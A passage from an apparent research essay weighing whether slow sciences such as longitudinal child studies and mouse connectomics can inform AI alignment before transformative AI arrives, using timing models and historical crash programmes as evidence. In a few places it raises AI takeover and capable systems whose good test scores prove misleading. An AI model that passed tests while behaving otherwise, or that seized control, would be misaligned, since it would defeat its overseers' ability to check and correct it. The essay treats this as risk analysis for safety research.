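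A commenter on the essay pointed out that strategy is about as purely cognitive as work gets, while other kinds of preparation, such as monitoring and defence against biological threats, have unavoidable delays. Ord's formula can be applied separately to each stage of a study. The chance that AI will soon be able to redo the statistical analysis of a finished dataset may well be near 90%, but the chance that it will supply three years of observations that nobody made is close to zero, so almost no discount applies to collecting them.

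### Observations need calendar time

Another reply to Nesov, from a commenter called avturchin, applies this to ageing. Much ageing research consists of collecting data about very slow processes. The more longitudinal data people collect now, the easier it will be for AI to continue the work, since AI can't go back and collect what is missing. The commenter therefore disagrees with the many people who say that human research on ageing is irrelevant because AI will solve it.

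The argument is sound, but it shows less than it seems to, because researchers can usually study other children later. If nobody films three-year-olds in 2027, an AI-assisted team can film other three-year-olds in 2030, perhaps with better equipment. Starting early gives a three-year head start: a ten-year study that starts now ends in 2036, and one that starts in December 2029 ends in 2039. Delay loses the observation permanently only when the subject itself is disappearing, as with an animal population that may not survive or an elderly observer's memory of it.

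Slow research is also easier to justify for ageing than for alignment. Data on ageing that arrive in 2036 will still be useful because old people will still want treatment. But if AI systems are designing their successors by then, a better account of childhood may have no users, even if the data are irreplaceable.

Slow studies also differ in how soon their data become useful. Researchers who measure a group of three- to six-year-olds every six months can compare ages after the first visit and measure change after the second. The Dunedin finding on self-control, by contrast, took decades. If transformative AI arrives in year three, one ten-year study can therefore have produced much more useful data than another.

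### Whether to plan for an early or a late arrival

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when work on distant existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster, does the most good. He wrote that people are "nearsighted with respect to time", so someone who works early on a distant problem may choose the wrong problem or approach, or do something that others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

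Other effects favour early work. A change of direction helps more the sooner it happens, and skills learned early are useful for longer. Growth also compounds. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some work also has serial depth, meaning that each stage must be finished before the next can begin, like the storeys of a skyscraper. He was least certain of this factor, partly because his examples from business involved a couple of years at most.

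The surveys Ord used in 2014 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 or 2050. A three-year timeline changes how much each of his considerations matters. The difficulty of predicting which research will help matters less when the systems in question resemble ones that people can already test. Resources also have little time to compound. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, resources grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 in three years and 2.4 to 7.5 in nine. But the need to do some work in sequence matters far more to a biologist than to the managers in Ord's business examples, because two stages can't overlap when the second needs animals that the first has to breed.

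None of this settles which timeline to plan for. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates the probability of a scenario from its leverage, which is how much good a given effort would do if that scenario came about. The usual argument is that early arrival has more leverage, because few people are preparing for it and AI systems are more likely to seize control. Another is that work for late arrival can wait, because there will be time to do it if AI comes late. Forethought answers that people can't always postpone such work without losing something. A longitudinal study is an especially clear example.

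Forethought compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Later arrival allows more time to build up money, people and understanding, but other institutions also have more time to prepare, so there may be less left for any one group to do. People tend to leave out the value of the future if AI takeover doesn't happen. Two Forethought researchers estimated this value separately. One put it 29% higher in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, the other put it 54% higher, and both put 2045 well below 2035. They reason that early arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people end up with nearly all the power, while late arrival gives authoritarian governments more influence.

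By these figures, a project that would reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would have to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. Forethought thinks people with relevant expertise and contacts who can start at once may meet that standard, and should plan for early arrival. It advises funders to plan for arrival closer to 2035, when they could spend large sums well, and people trying to improve the future in other ways to plan for later still. The researchers admit that they could easily have given different estimates on another day. They wrote in January 2026, before the evidence that moved several forecasts earlier, though that evidence changes the probability of early arrival more than its leverage.

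Few ethologists or developmental psychologists are the kind of people Forethought has in mind for urgent direct work. One who needs two years to learn what AI developers could use would be ready at the end of 2028, perhaps after the first automated AI researchers arrive. But a psychologist who already works with a developer could contribute sooner if they could turn an existing set of children's responses into a test by next spring. The same field can contain both people, so this decision shouldn't be made for all of neuroscience or ethology at once.

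In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord says he would rather people did not choose a single date for transformative AI. His own median is 2038, and he told Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for early arrival, just as a mayor should prepare if the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have moved from hedging against early arrival to betting on it. New research fields, foundational research and doctorates are rarely the best choice over three years, but they can have very large effects over ten. When Allan Dafoe described "AI governance" to Ord about ten years ago, Ord did not know what the phrase meant, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because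 he thought AGI might be too close.

These examples all come from projects that had time to succeed, and we have none from worlds where transformative AI came first. They do show how planning for short timelines can fail. If Ord had acted on the early date, he would not have written his book. A whole field should divide its effort, with some teams preparing for 2028 and others for 2038, but a single team with one grant still has to choose between them.

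### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. A team can do one of three projects. Project A takes one year and is worth 10 points, project B takes three years and is worth 20, and project C takes ten years and is worth 40. A project earns its points only if the team finishes it before transformative AI arrives, so its score is its points multiplied by the chance of finishing in time.

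| Project | Value | Chance, later AI | Score | Chance, earlier AI | Score | Score if unfinished work keeps some value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 year) | 10 | 75% | 7.5 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| B (3 years) | 20 | 45% | 9 | 20% | 4 | 7.2 |
| C (10 years) | 40 | 20% | 8 | 10% | 4 | 5.8 |

Under the later forecast, B wins and C also beats A. Under the earlier forecast, A wins because its chance falls by only a third, while B's falls by more than half. The later forecast isn't especially optimistic. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord reports a distribution from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, for when AI will match top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. It implies a 72% chance that a project ending in January 2029 finishes before such AI arrives, and a 24% chance for one ending in January 2037. Kokotajlo made this forecast before the evidence of late 2026.

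The last column keeps the earlier forecast but supposes that B retains 20% of its value if AI arrives before it is finished, and C retains 5%. If *p* is the chance of finishing first, *V* the value and *r* the share that survives, then:

score = *V* × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*)

For B this is 20 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 7.2. For C it is 40 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 5.8. Both now beat A. B overtakes A once it retains more than about 6% of its value if unfinished, and C needs to retain less than 3%. If C could retain 9%, it would overtake B as well, because even a small share of 40 adds a lot to its score. Giving A 20% credit for unfinished work has a smaller effect, raising its score to 6, which is above C but still below B.

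So the dispute over Nesov's argument is largely about *r*, which is the chance that somebody continues the work multiplied by the share of the value they could then recover. B's 20% might be a 40% chance of recovering half. If Jurkovic is right and an obscure project has only a 10% chance of finding anyone to continue it, B's *r* falls to 5% and its score to 4.8. If C's *r* falls by the same factor, C scores about 4.5. A then has the highest score again, even though nobody's forecast has changed. *r* can even be negative if the unfinished work would mislead whoever inherits it.

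The scores also leave out how much of the team's time each project takes, which is rarely the same. After finishing A, the team can start another project. Suppose it does three one-year projects in a row, each worth 10, and that with the earlier forecast their chances of finishing before transformative AI are 50%, 35% and 20%. Together they score 10.5, compared with 7.2 for B. This is Charbel-Raphaël's point about the other work a team gives up, and it is a strong one if B occupies everybody for three years and the team has a second and third good short project to do. But a longitudinal study often doesn't occupy everybody, and the same people may have time for a one-year project between visits to the families.

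## What did past crash programmes take from slow sciences?

That example used invented figures, but people have run slow research against real deadlines. A crash programme tries to do in a few years what would normally take much longer, usually by spending heavily and running several stages at once. The first four programmes in the table achieved their main aims. The US "war on cancer" and the European Union's Human Brain Project did not, though each produced something useful.

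| Programme | Dates | Money, in the prices of the time | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation safety in the Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | Part of about $2 billion | Protect workers from plutonium |
| COVID-19 vaccines | January–December 2020 | About $18 billion for the main US programme | Prevent illness from a new virus |
| RECOVERY trial | March–June 2020, for its first major success | First grant of about £2.1 million | Find drugs that reduce deaths from COVID-19 |
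| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | About $2.7 billion in the US | Read the sequence of human DNA |
| War on cancer | From 1971 | About $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years | Cure cancer |
| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | About €600 million | Simulate a human brain |

### A limit for plutonium in two weeks

In January 1944, the Manhattan Project, the US programme to build an atomic bomb, was about to expose thousands of workers to plutonium, which scientists had so far made only in milligrams. On 5 January, Glenn Seaborg, one of plutonium's discoverers, warned the project's health director in Chicago, Robert Stone, that even tiny amounts might do serious harm if they stayed in the body. Two weeks later, the project's managers adopted a limit of 5 micrograms per person. They had no data on how any living body handles plutonium, according to Moss and Eckhardt's *The Human Plutonium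 Injection Experiments* (1995).

They did have data on radium. From 1917, young women at a factory in Orange, New Jersey, painted luminous dials with radium paint and shaped their brushes with their lips. Nine of them died between 1922 and 1924. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2021) traces the next two decades of measurement, from crude tests of the women's breath to a method that the physicist Robley Evans developed in the 1930s. Evans combined measurements of exhaled radon and whole-body gamma rays, and could detect a tenth of a microgram of radium.

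By February 1941, a committee had good measurements of the radium in 27 people. The 20 who carried between 1.2 and 23 micrograms all had some injury, and the seven who carried less than 0.5 had none. The committee set the limit at 0.1 micrograms, about a tenth of the lowest amount known to have done harm. Stone then scaled this limit to plutonium, which emits the same kind of radiation as radium but much less of it per microgram. After allowing for the energy of the particles, Stone estimated that plutonium was 50 times less dangerous, which gave a limit of 5 micrograms. The calculation was quick because other people had spent the 24 years between the first exposures and the radium standard finding out what the radium limit should be.

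The dial painters also influenced how the laboratories worked. Louis Hempelmann, who ran the health group at Los Alamos, recalled that the project's doctors visited a dial-painting plant in Boston and copied its procedures. An official quoted by the Nuclear Museum thought managers could reasonably have rejected the extreme precautions their doctors wanted if it hadn't been for the dial painters.

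Joseph Hamilton's laboratory in Berkeley received 11 milligrams of plutonium, about 2% of what the pilot reactor had made by then, and began giving it to rats in February 1944. Within weeks, the team knew that rats absorbed almost none of the plutonium they swallowed. Other results were worse than expected. Plutonium collected in the liver, and in bone it stayed on the surface, close to the marrow that makes blood cells. After three weeks, the rats were excreting it about ten times more slowly than radium. The project cut the limit to 1 microgram. Moss and Eckhardt date the change to July 1945, the month of the first bomb test, while the US government's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) dates it to that spring. Either way, most of the wartime work had taken place under the higher limit.

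Nobody could yet tell how much plutonium a worker had absorbed, and animals were a poor guide because excretion rates differed up to fivefold between species. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors therefore injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium and measured how much they excreted. The injections could not benefit the patients, and investigators who later examined 16 of their charts found evidence of consent in only one. ACHRE acknowledges that the measurements were useful, and laboratories still use a modified version of the method to monitor workers. The episode is also a warning that people may excuse unethical research when they face a deadline, a risk that applies to any plan to hurry studies of children.

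The evidence on cancer came too late for the war. The dial painters' cancers had appeared 12 to 23 years after exposure, so no wartime experiment could have shown whether plutonium caused such cancers. In 1949, results from rats and mice suggested that plutonium was 15 times as damaging as an amount of radium with the same radioactivity, and an international conference recommended a limit of 0.1 micrograms. Los Alamos objected that this would disrupt production. Further corrections for how much plutonium and radium rodents and humans retain raised the figure to about 0.6, and in 1950 the US government settled on 0.5. That was a tenth of the 1944 limit, which had been based on a factor that the head of the plutonium work thought "probably represents worst case".

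Studies in longer-lived animals took even longer. The University of Utah's *Provisional Report* (2000) describes a 35-year study (1952 to 1987) of beagles injected with radium. The comparison of these dogs with beagles given plutonium was still in progress in 2000.

The wartime workers seem to have been lucky. Of the 26 Los Alamos workers whom doctors followed most closely, one developed a bone cancer that plutonium may have caused. Moss and Eckhardt, who both worked for Los Alamos, say the safety practices were mostly successful but accept that the numbers are too small to prove it.

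### Vaccines that were partly designed already

Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Oncology Care and Clinical Trials* contrasts this with the 10 to 20 years that vaccines usually take from basic science to licensing. The comparison exaggerates the speed-up, because the basic science for this vaccine began long before 2020.

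A coronavirus enters cells using its spike protein, which changes shape in the process. The immune system needs to learn the shape the spike has before entry, but the isolated protein tends to switch to the later shape. In 2013, structural biologists solved a similar problem in RSV, a common respiratory virus. Several of them then turned to MERS, a dangerous coronavirus that had appeared in 2012. In 2017, they reported that two small substitutions held the MERS spike in its earlier shape and improved the immune response in mice. MERS had caused few cases outside the Middle East and South Korea, so a funder looking for quick returns might well have passed over this work.

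In January 2020, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health and the company Moderna made the same two substitutions in the new virus's spike, and finalized the vaccine's sequence three days after the virus's genome was published. The delivery method was also old. The vaccine carries messenger RNA, from which cells make the spike, and Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter such RNA so that it causes less inflammation.

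The evidence from humans was gathered during the crash programme itself. Moderna gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March, and large trials of the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines began in late July. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, eight vaccinated participants fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group. Public money allowed companies to build factories and make doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. This avoided a long wait but risked wasting the doses. Pfizer declined US development money but had an advance order worth nearly $2 billion.

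Money could not shorten the three or four weeks between doses, or the two months that the US regulator wanted at least half the participants to be followed after their second dose. The pandemic also shortened the trials, because a vaccine trial can produce a result only after enough participants have fallen ill, and many people were catching the disease. The same trial of a vaccine for a rare disease might have taken many years.

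Some answers came after the decision to vaccinate. Nobody knew in December 2020 how long protection would last. Regulators confirmed in 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated, that the vaccines could cause a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. The companies also began vaccinating their placebo groups, for good ethical reasons, which ended the best comparison for studying long-term effects.

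### RECOVERY: a simple trial of old drugs

The RECOVERY trial (Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy) tested possible treatments on patients in British hospitals. *Benefit assessment of digital health applications* reports that the trial's organisers planned it in two days and enrolled the first patient after nine days. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reports that 11,303 patients joined at 176 hospital organisations between 19 March and 8 June 2020, or nearly 140 a day.

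This was possible because the trial required very little work from busy doctors. Almost any patient in hospital with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 could join. A website assigned treatments at random, and staff filled in one follow-up form when the patient left hospital or died, or after 28 days. National health records supplied much of the remaining data. Patients and doctors knew which drug was being given. That would be a serious weakness in a study of how people feel, but it matters much less when the outcome is death.

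*Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces this approach to ISIS-2, a 1980s study of heart attack treatments. The ISIS-2 organisers had realised that they could run a trial inside ordinary hospital care if enrolling a patient took almost no work. So RECOVERY took its way of running trials, as well as its knowledge about drugs, from earlier research.

Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had been in use for about 60 years when COVID-19 appeared. Doctors knew its side effects well enough to test it safely, but they didn't know whether it would work against COVID-19 and disagreed about whether to give it. Steroids calm inflammation, which was damaging patients' lungs, but they can also weaken the immune response to a virus. Many guidelines advised against them, while some hospitals gave them to as many as half their patients.

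RECOVERY assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care alone. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the first group and 25.7% of the second had died. After adjustment for age, the death rate was 17% lower with the drug (95% interval 7% to 25%). The effect depended heavily on how ill the patients were when they joined:

| Breathing support at the start | Died, dexamethasone | Died, usual care | Ratio of death rates (95% interval) |
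|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |

The drug therefore prevented roughly one death for every eight patients on a ventilator, and may have harmed those who needed no oxygen.

The trial had to be large to show this. Its steering committee calculated that if 20% of patients died under usual care, 2,000 patients on the drug and 4,000 on usual care would give at least a 90% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths, at a strict threshold for statistical significance. By the same calculation, a trial a tenth of the size would have had about a 9% chance. Other researchers ran many trials that were too small. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* notes that six other randomised trials of steroids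 found no difference in deaths, and that the favourable pooled result depended strongly on RECOVERY. Small trials often miss real effects, so those six results are weak evidence against the drug. But much of the case for it rests on one trial, and researchers stopped other steroid studies once RECOVERY's results were out.

Publication hardly delayed the use of the result. The University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020) announced it on 16 June, eight days after recruitment to that part of the trial closed, and the final journal version appeared the following February. The organisers released negative results just as quickly, though in medicine these usually take years longer to appear. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* describes the finding that hydroxychloroquine did not help as somewhat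 overlooked but important, because prominent people had promoted the drug and many patients were taking it.

Slow sciences will rarely have the same advantages. *Additional consensus recommendations for conducting complex innovative trials of oncology agents* lists four: a sudden, large supply of patients with no proven treatment, research staff moved from other work, mostly familiar drugs, and an outcome doctors could record after 28 days. Cancer researchers have far more money and research subjects than ethologists who study chimpanzees, yet even they describe these conditions as untypical of their field.

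### The genome and the machines that read it

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA within 15 years, and finished in 13. It built on a chemical method of reading DNA from 1977 and the first automatic machines from the late 1980s. To put fragments of sequence in order, scientists also needed maps of landmarks along the chromosomes, and they built some of these by tracing how landmarks passed from grandparents to parents to children. Since 1984, a centre in Paris had been collecting and sharing DNA from suitable families, many of them from Utah. No amount of money could have produced three generations of people in the 1990s, so the project relied on families who were already alive and whose blood had already been collected.

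The Human Genome Project produced most of its sequence near the end. Its laboratories spent the early years on maps, pilot projects and better machines. Then, in about 15 months up to June 2000, they went from covering about a tenth of the genome to about nine tenths. Faster sequencing machines had reached the market in 1998, and competition from a private company, Celera, gave the public laboratories a reason to buy them quickly. A team that had tried to sequence the whole genome in 1990 would have spent far more per letter, so the project benefited from waiting for better tools while doing the groundwork.

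The project also changed when scientists shared their data. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the leading laboratories agreed to post new stretches of sequence online within 24 hours, without waiting to publish. It is hard to say how much this sped up the project. The machines determined how quickly laboratories could read DNA, while early release mainly let everyone else, such as a team hunting for a disease gene, start using the sequence years sooner.

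After the genome was sequenced, biologists still did not know what most of it does. Scientists had found the gene behind cystic fibrosis in 1989, but the first drug to correct the faulty protein reached patients only in 2012. The "complete" genome of 2003 also left out about 8%, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not put in order. Another consortium published those in 2022, using newer machines. The project could declare success with most of the biology still to do because it had promised a sequence rather than an explanation.

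### Why money did not cure cancer

The campaigners behind the war on cancer promised the American public that a cure was close, and a cure would have required an explanation of the disease. Some hoped to have it by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. President Nixon asked for the kind of effort that had split the atom and put people on the Moon, and he signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The National Cancer Institute's annual budget rose from about $230 million that year to about $815 million in 1977.

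The optimism had some basis. During the 1960s, doctors had learned to cure some children with leukaemia by combining drugs that each failed alone. But they had found the combinations largely by trial and error, and nobody knew which genes go wrong in a cancer cell. Without that knowledge, researchers could test more drugs of the same kind but had little idea what other kinds to look for. The institute also spent heavily on searching for viruses that cause human cancer, although most human cancers turned out not to come from viruses.

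The search still helped indirectly. In 1976, scientists studying a virus that causes tumours in chickens found that the virus's cancer-causing gene was a copy of a normal gene from the animals' own cells. This helped show that cancer often begins with damage to a cell's own genes, and that the damage differs from one cancer to another. Treatments based on such knowledge took decades to develop. Researchers noticed an abnormal chromosome in one type of leukaemia in 1960, and the first drug aimed at its effects, imatinib, reached patients in 2001.

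The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. Better treatment and earlier detection helped, but a large part of the fall came from people giving up smoking or never starting. Slow studies had supplied the evidence against smoking well before 1971. One of them, which began following British doctors in 1951, linked smoking to lung cancer within a few years. The campaign for a cure gave this evidence much less attention than it deserved. A crash programme can neglect a useful result that a slow science has already produced, because the result does not look like the breakthrough the programme promised.

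### A simulated brain with most of the measurements missing

In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013, the European Union made the Human Brain Project one of its two scientific "flagships", with possible funding of a billion euros over a decade. The project planned to combine existing knowledge of the brain in one computer simulation, which scientists could then use to study diseases and design new kinds of computer.

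In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to how the Human Brain Project was run. Many also thought it was too early to try to simulate a whole human brain. A critical review followed, and in 2015 the project removed the small executive group that included Markram. Under new leadership it put more effort into shared tools. By the end it had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers with brain-inspired chips and an online platform for data and models called EBRAINS, but no working simulation of a human brain. Some of its researchers also built models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons plan epilepsy operations.

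The best-known result of the original approach came from Markram's separate Swiss project. In 2015, after about two decades of laboratory measurements, his team published a model of a speck of rat brain containing about 31,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. Even in that speck, the team had directly measured only a small share of the connections and estimated the rest from general rules. More computing power would have allowed a larger model with the same gaps. Current brain-mapping projects are collecting some of the missing measurements.

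The genome laboratories could read a stretch of DNA again and count the errors. The Human Brain Project had no comparable way to find out how wrong its model was, and this was probably a deeper problem. Even if the project had built a model with 86 billion simulated neurons that produced rhythms similar to those of a real brain, many wrong models could have done the same. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and they still cannot reliably predict the worm's behaviour from it.

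### How far the comparison holds

We can't tell from these six programmes how often crash programmes succeed, because four of them were chosen for the table largely as famous successes. The pandemic offers a fairer sample, because many teams worked on the same disease at the same time. *Randomized Trials Fit for the 21st Century* says that many COVID-19 trials other than RECOVERY had complicated rules and too few patients to give clear answers about the outcomes that matter most. Few trials were designed like RECOVERY, although all of them were urgent.

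In 1984, the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than 40 years and many billions of dollars later, there is still no effective vaccine. HIV mutates quickly and hides most of the parts that a vaccine could target, and scientists had no equivalent of the two substitutions that stabilised the coronavirus spike protein.

Hindsight also makes slow research look more useful than it was. We can easily trace the plutonium limit back to the dial painters and the vaccine back to MERS, but nobody keeps a list of the careful long studies that were never used in an emergency. The successes suggest that crash programmes need evidence gathered beforehand, but a funder can't learn from them which evidence to gather or how likely any one long study is to be useful.

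A measurable target seems to help, but it isn't enough. Cancer deaths are easy to count, yet the war on cancer failed for 20 years to bring the death rate down. RECOVERY's doctors could also count deaths, but they knew each patient's outcome within 28 days and had several plausible drugs ready to try. Cancer researchers often waited years to learn whether a treatment worked, and they had few good ideas about what to try next.

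Alignment researchers have fast tests and plenty of methods to try, but they may lack a trustworthy measure of success. A crash programme could probably reduce how often a model breaks a rule in a test. But people mainly want to know how a much more capable system will behave when nobody can check its work, and a good score today may be weak evidence of that. Doctors use the term "surrogate outcome" for an early sign that stands in for the result they care about. For example, many of the small COVID-19 trials measured time to clinical improvement instead of deaths. Several treatments that seemed to help in small trials then failed to reduce deaths in the large ones. Medical researchers could find this out by running the large trials, but if an AI system were capable of taking control, people might not be able to recover from discovering that its good test scores had been misleading.

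Of the six, radiation safety in the Manhattan Project is the closest parallel. Cancer, the most important harm, would take many years to appear, so the doctors relied on a measure available at once, the amount of metal in the body. They trusted it because people who had already absorbed a similar substance had been followed for long enough to see the effects. AI alignment has no comparable record, because nobody has watched a superhuman AI system turn out badly. The best reason to expect the slow sciences to help is that humans and other animals are the only minds scientists have followed from early life to death, both with and without supervision.

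But Stone could use well-understood physics to apply findings about radium to plutonium, and his answer was still wrong by a factor of ten because the two metals settle in different parts of the body. Nobody has a comparable way to turn a finding about children or chimpanzees into a prediction about an AI model. Anyone who tries will need to check the method on AI systems that people can already test, as Hamilton did with rats, and to expect that it will miss some important differences nobody thought to include.

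## Could a map of a mammal's brain arrive in time?

The Human Brain Project tried to simulate a brain without a complete map of one. Such a map, or connectome, shows the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Nobody has finished one for any mammal, but some neuroscientists want to map a whole mouse brain soon enough to help with AI alignment. A mouse matures quickly, so the time needed depends almost entirely on how fast researchers can map its brain.

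### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Researchers first treat a dead animal's brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place. They then have to see branches of neurons much finer than the roughly 200 nanometres an ordinary light microscope can resolve. Traditionally, they cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies. Once the tissue is five to twenty times its original width, a light microscope can show where neurons connect.

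Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron through them. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together. Correcting these errors is called proofreading, and people still do much of it by hand. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), proofreading a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes. A mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches, can take 40 hours or more.

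### The record so far

The first connectome, the worm's wiring diagram of 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that faster electron microscopes and AI tracing have cut the cost to roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

The first complete map of an adult fly's brain was made from images of a female's brain that scientists had published by 2018. The FlyWire project began correcting the tracing of neurons in those images in 2019 and published its map of 139,255 neurons in October 2024, more than five years after the images were ready.

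In September 2026, after about ten years of work, a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the map contains 166,000 neurons, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. The team had posted its data online in October 2025, so other scientists could use it almost a year before the journal article appeared.

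Scientists can now compare the brains of male and female flies in detail, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Male flies court females by singing with their wings, so differences in wiring may show where that instinct comes from. Supporters of a mouse connectome want to compare mammals with different social instincts in the same way.

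Mapping of mammal brains has reached about a cubic millimetre. The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. Its main results appeared in 2025, nine years after the programme began. The block is about a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain and contains some 200,000 cells. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers had comprehensively traced only about 1,500 of the block's neurons, which took years and over a million manual corrections.

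### What a whole mouse would cost

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. In 2023, *Scaling up connectomics*, from the British research charity Wellcome, proposed mapping all of them within 10 to 15 years, or by 2033–2038. Wellcome estimated that imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading with 2023 technology would take about 100,000 person-years and cost another $7–21 billion.

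Even that estimate may be too low. It works out to about three hours per neuron. At 40 hours per neuron, the job would take 1.4 million person-years. The three-hour and 40-hour figures may reflect different standards of completeness, since tracing a neuron's main branches takes far less time than correcting all of its smallest ones.

Software has improved since 2023. In May 2025, Google released PATHFINDER, which learned what real neurons look like from thousands of human-checked examples. It checks whether joining two fragments, as proposed by another program, would produce a plausible neuron. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Nobody has tried it on a whole mouse brain, but if it reduced proofreading as much there, Wellcome's proofreading bill would fall to roughly $90–260 million and the labour to 1,250 person-years.

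Proofreading would then cost about as much as imaging, and the five years of imaging would become the main delay. A funder could halve the imaging time by buying twice as many microscopes.

### Giving each neuron a barcode

E11 Bio, a US non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Electron microscope images are grey, so software and people lose track of which branch is which where thousands of fine branches run side by side. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, labels neurons with different combinations of proteins to distinguish them.

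The researchers designed 18 proteins that fill a whole cell and put the gene for each into a separate batch of viruses. They injected the mixture into a mouse's brain, where every neuron picked up a random combination that serves as its barcode. Each protein is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁸ − 1, or 262,143, possible barcodes. The researchers then expanded the tissue fivefold and stained, imaged and washed it seven times to show which proteins each cell contained. Their software uses the barcodes first to find the boundaries between neurons and then to reconnect broken pieces, even across a gap where tissue is missing.

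Payne and colleagues published their first full results in October 2025. In a small block of hippocampus, a region involved in memory, 80% of cells had a barcode that no other cell in the block shared. The software could trace a labelled neuron eight times as far before making an error as it could with single-colour images from a light microscope. The comparison didn't include electron microscopy, which was used to make the fly maps, or neurons that hadn't taken up the labels. The team estimates that this brain contained about 100,000 different barcodes. Spread over 70 million neurons, about 700 neurons would share each barcode on average. Doubling the number of proteins to 36 would allow nearly 69 billion combinations.

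The block was also tiny, at 10 million cubic microns, or a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. A mouse brain is about 50,000 times as large. In December 2024, Payne predicted in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* a whole mouse connectome within five years, by December 2029. The plan was to increase both the volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold each year. At that rate, growing 50,000-fold takes 4.7 years, which leaves almost no slack even counting from December 2024. As of May 2026, E11 Bio had announced no larger volume on its blog.

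Damaged slices are another obstacle. When Payne and colleagues published their results, nobody had traced neurons through a piece of sliced tissue one millimetre long in every dimension, and a whole mouse brain would require doing that about 500 times. PRISM is meant to help by tracing neurons across gaps, but so far the evidence comes from the small block.

### A plan to map brains for alignment

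In IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (2025), Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne ask the US government to spend $150 million over five years to map five mammal brains. Payne leads E11 Bio, and Marblestone runs the organisation that helped set it up, so both know the technology well and have an interest in its success. They want to study circuits deep in the brain that produce reward signals and steer mammals towards bonding, parenting and play. They hope to learn from these circuits how to design better reward signals for training AI.

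Two of the brains would come from a male and a female mouse. The others would come from a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs; a naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies; and a tree shrew, which is territorial. Comparing them should help separate wiring that mammals share from wiring that is associated with a particular social life.

If the money arrived in January 2027, their schedule would run as follows:

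| Year | Planned result |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Microscopes installed and images of 10 cubic millimetres released |
| 2028 | A complete male mouse connectome |
| 2029 | Labelled reward circuits, and an online viewer for AI laboratories |
| 2030 | Three more species, and an event where alignment researchers look for useful circuits |
| 2031 | Final datasets |

The schedule is very optimistic. The first year's images would cover a thousand times the volume of the PRISM pilot, whereas Payne's own roadmap assumed tenfold growth a year. Even if everything went to plan, alignment researchers would have a map of the reward circuits of only one species by the end of 2029. An AI developer would then have to turn a wiring diagram into a training signal, which nobody has done.

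The plan has a better chance of meeting the later deadlines, provided that the images exist by the time AI takes over research.

### Emulating a brain

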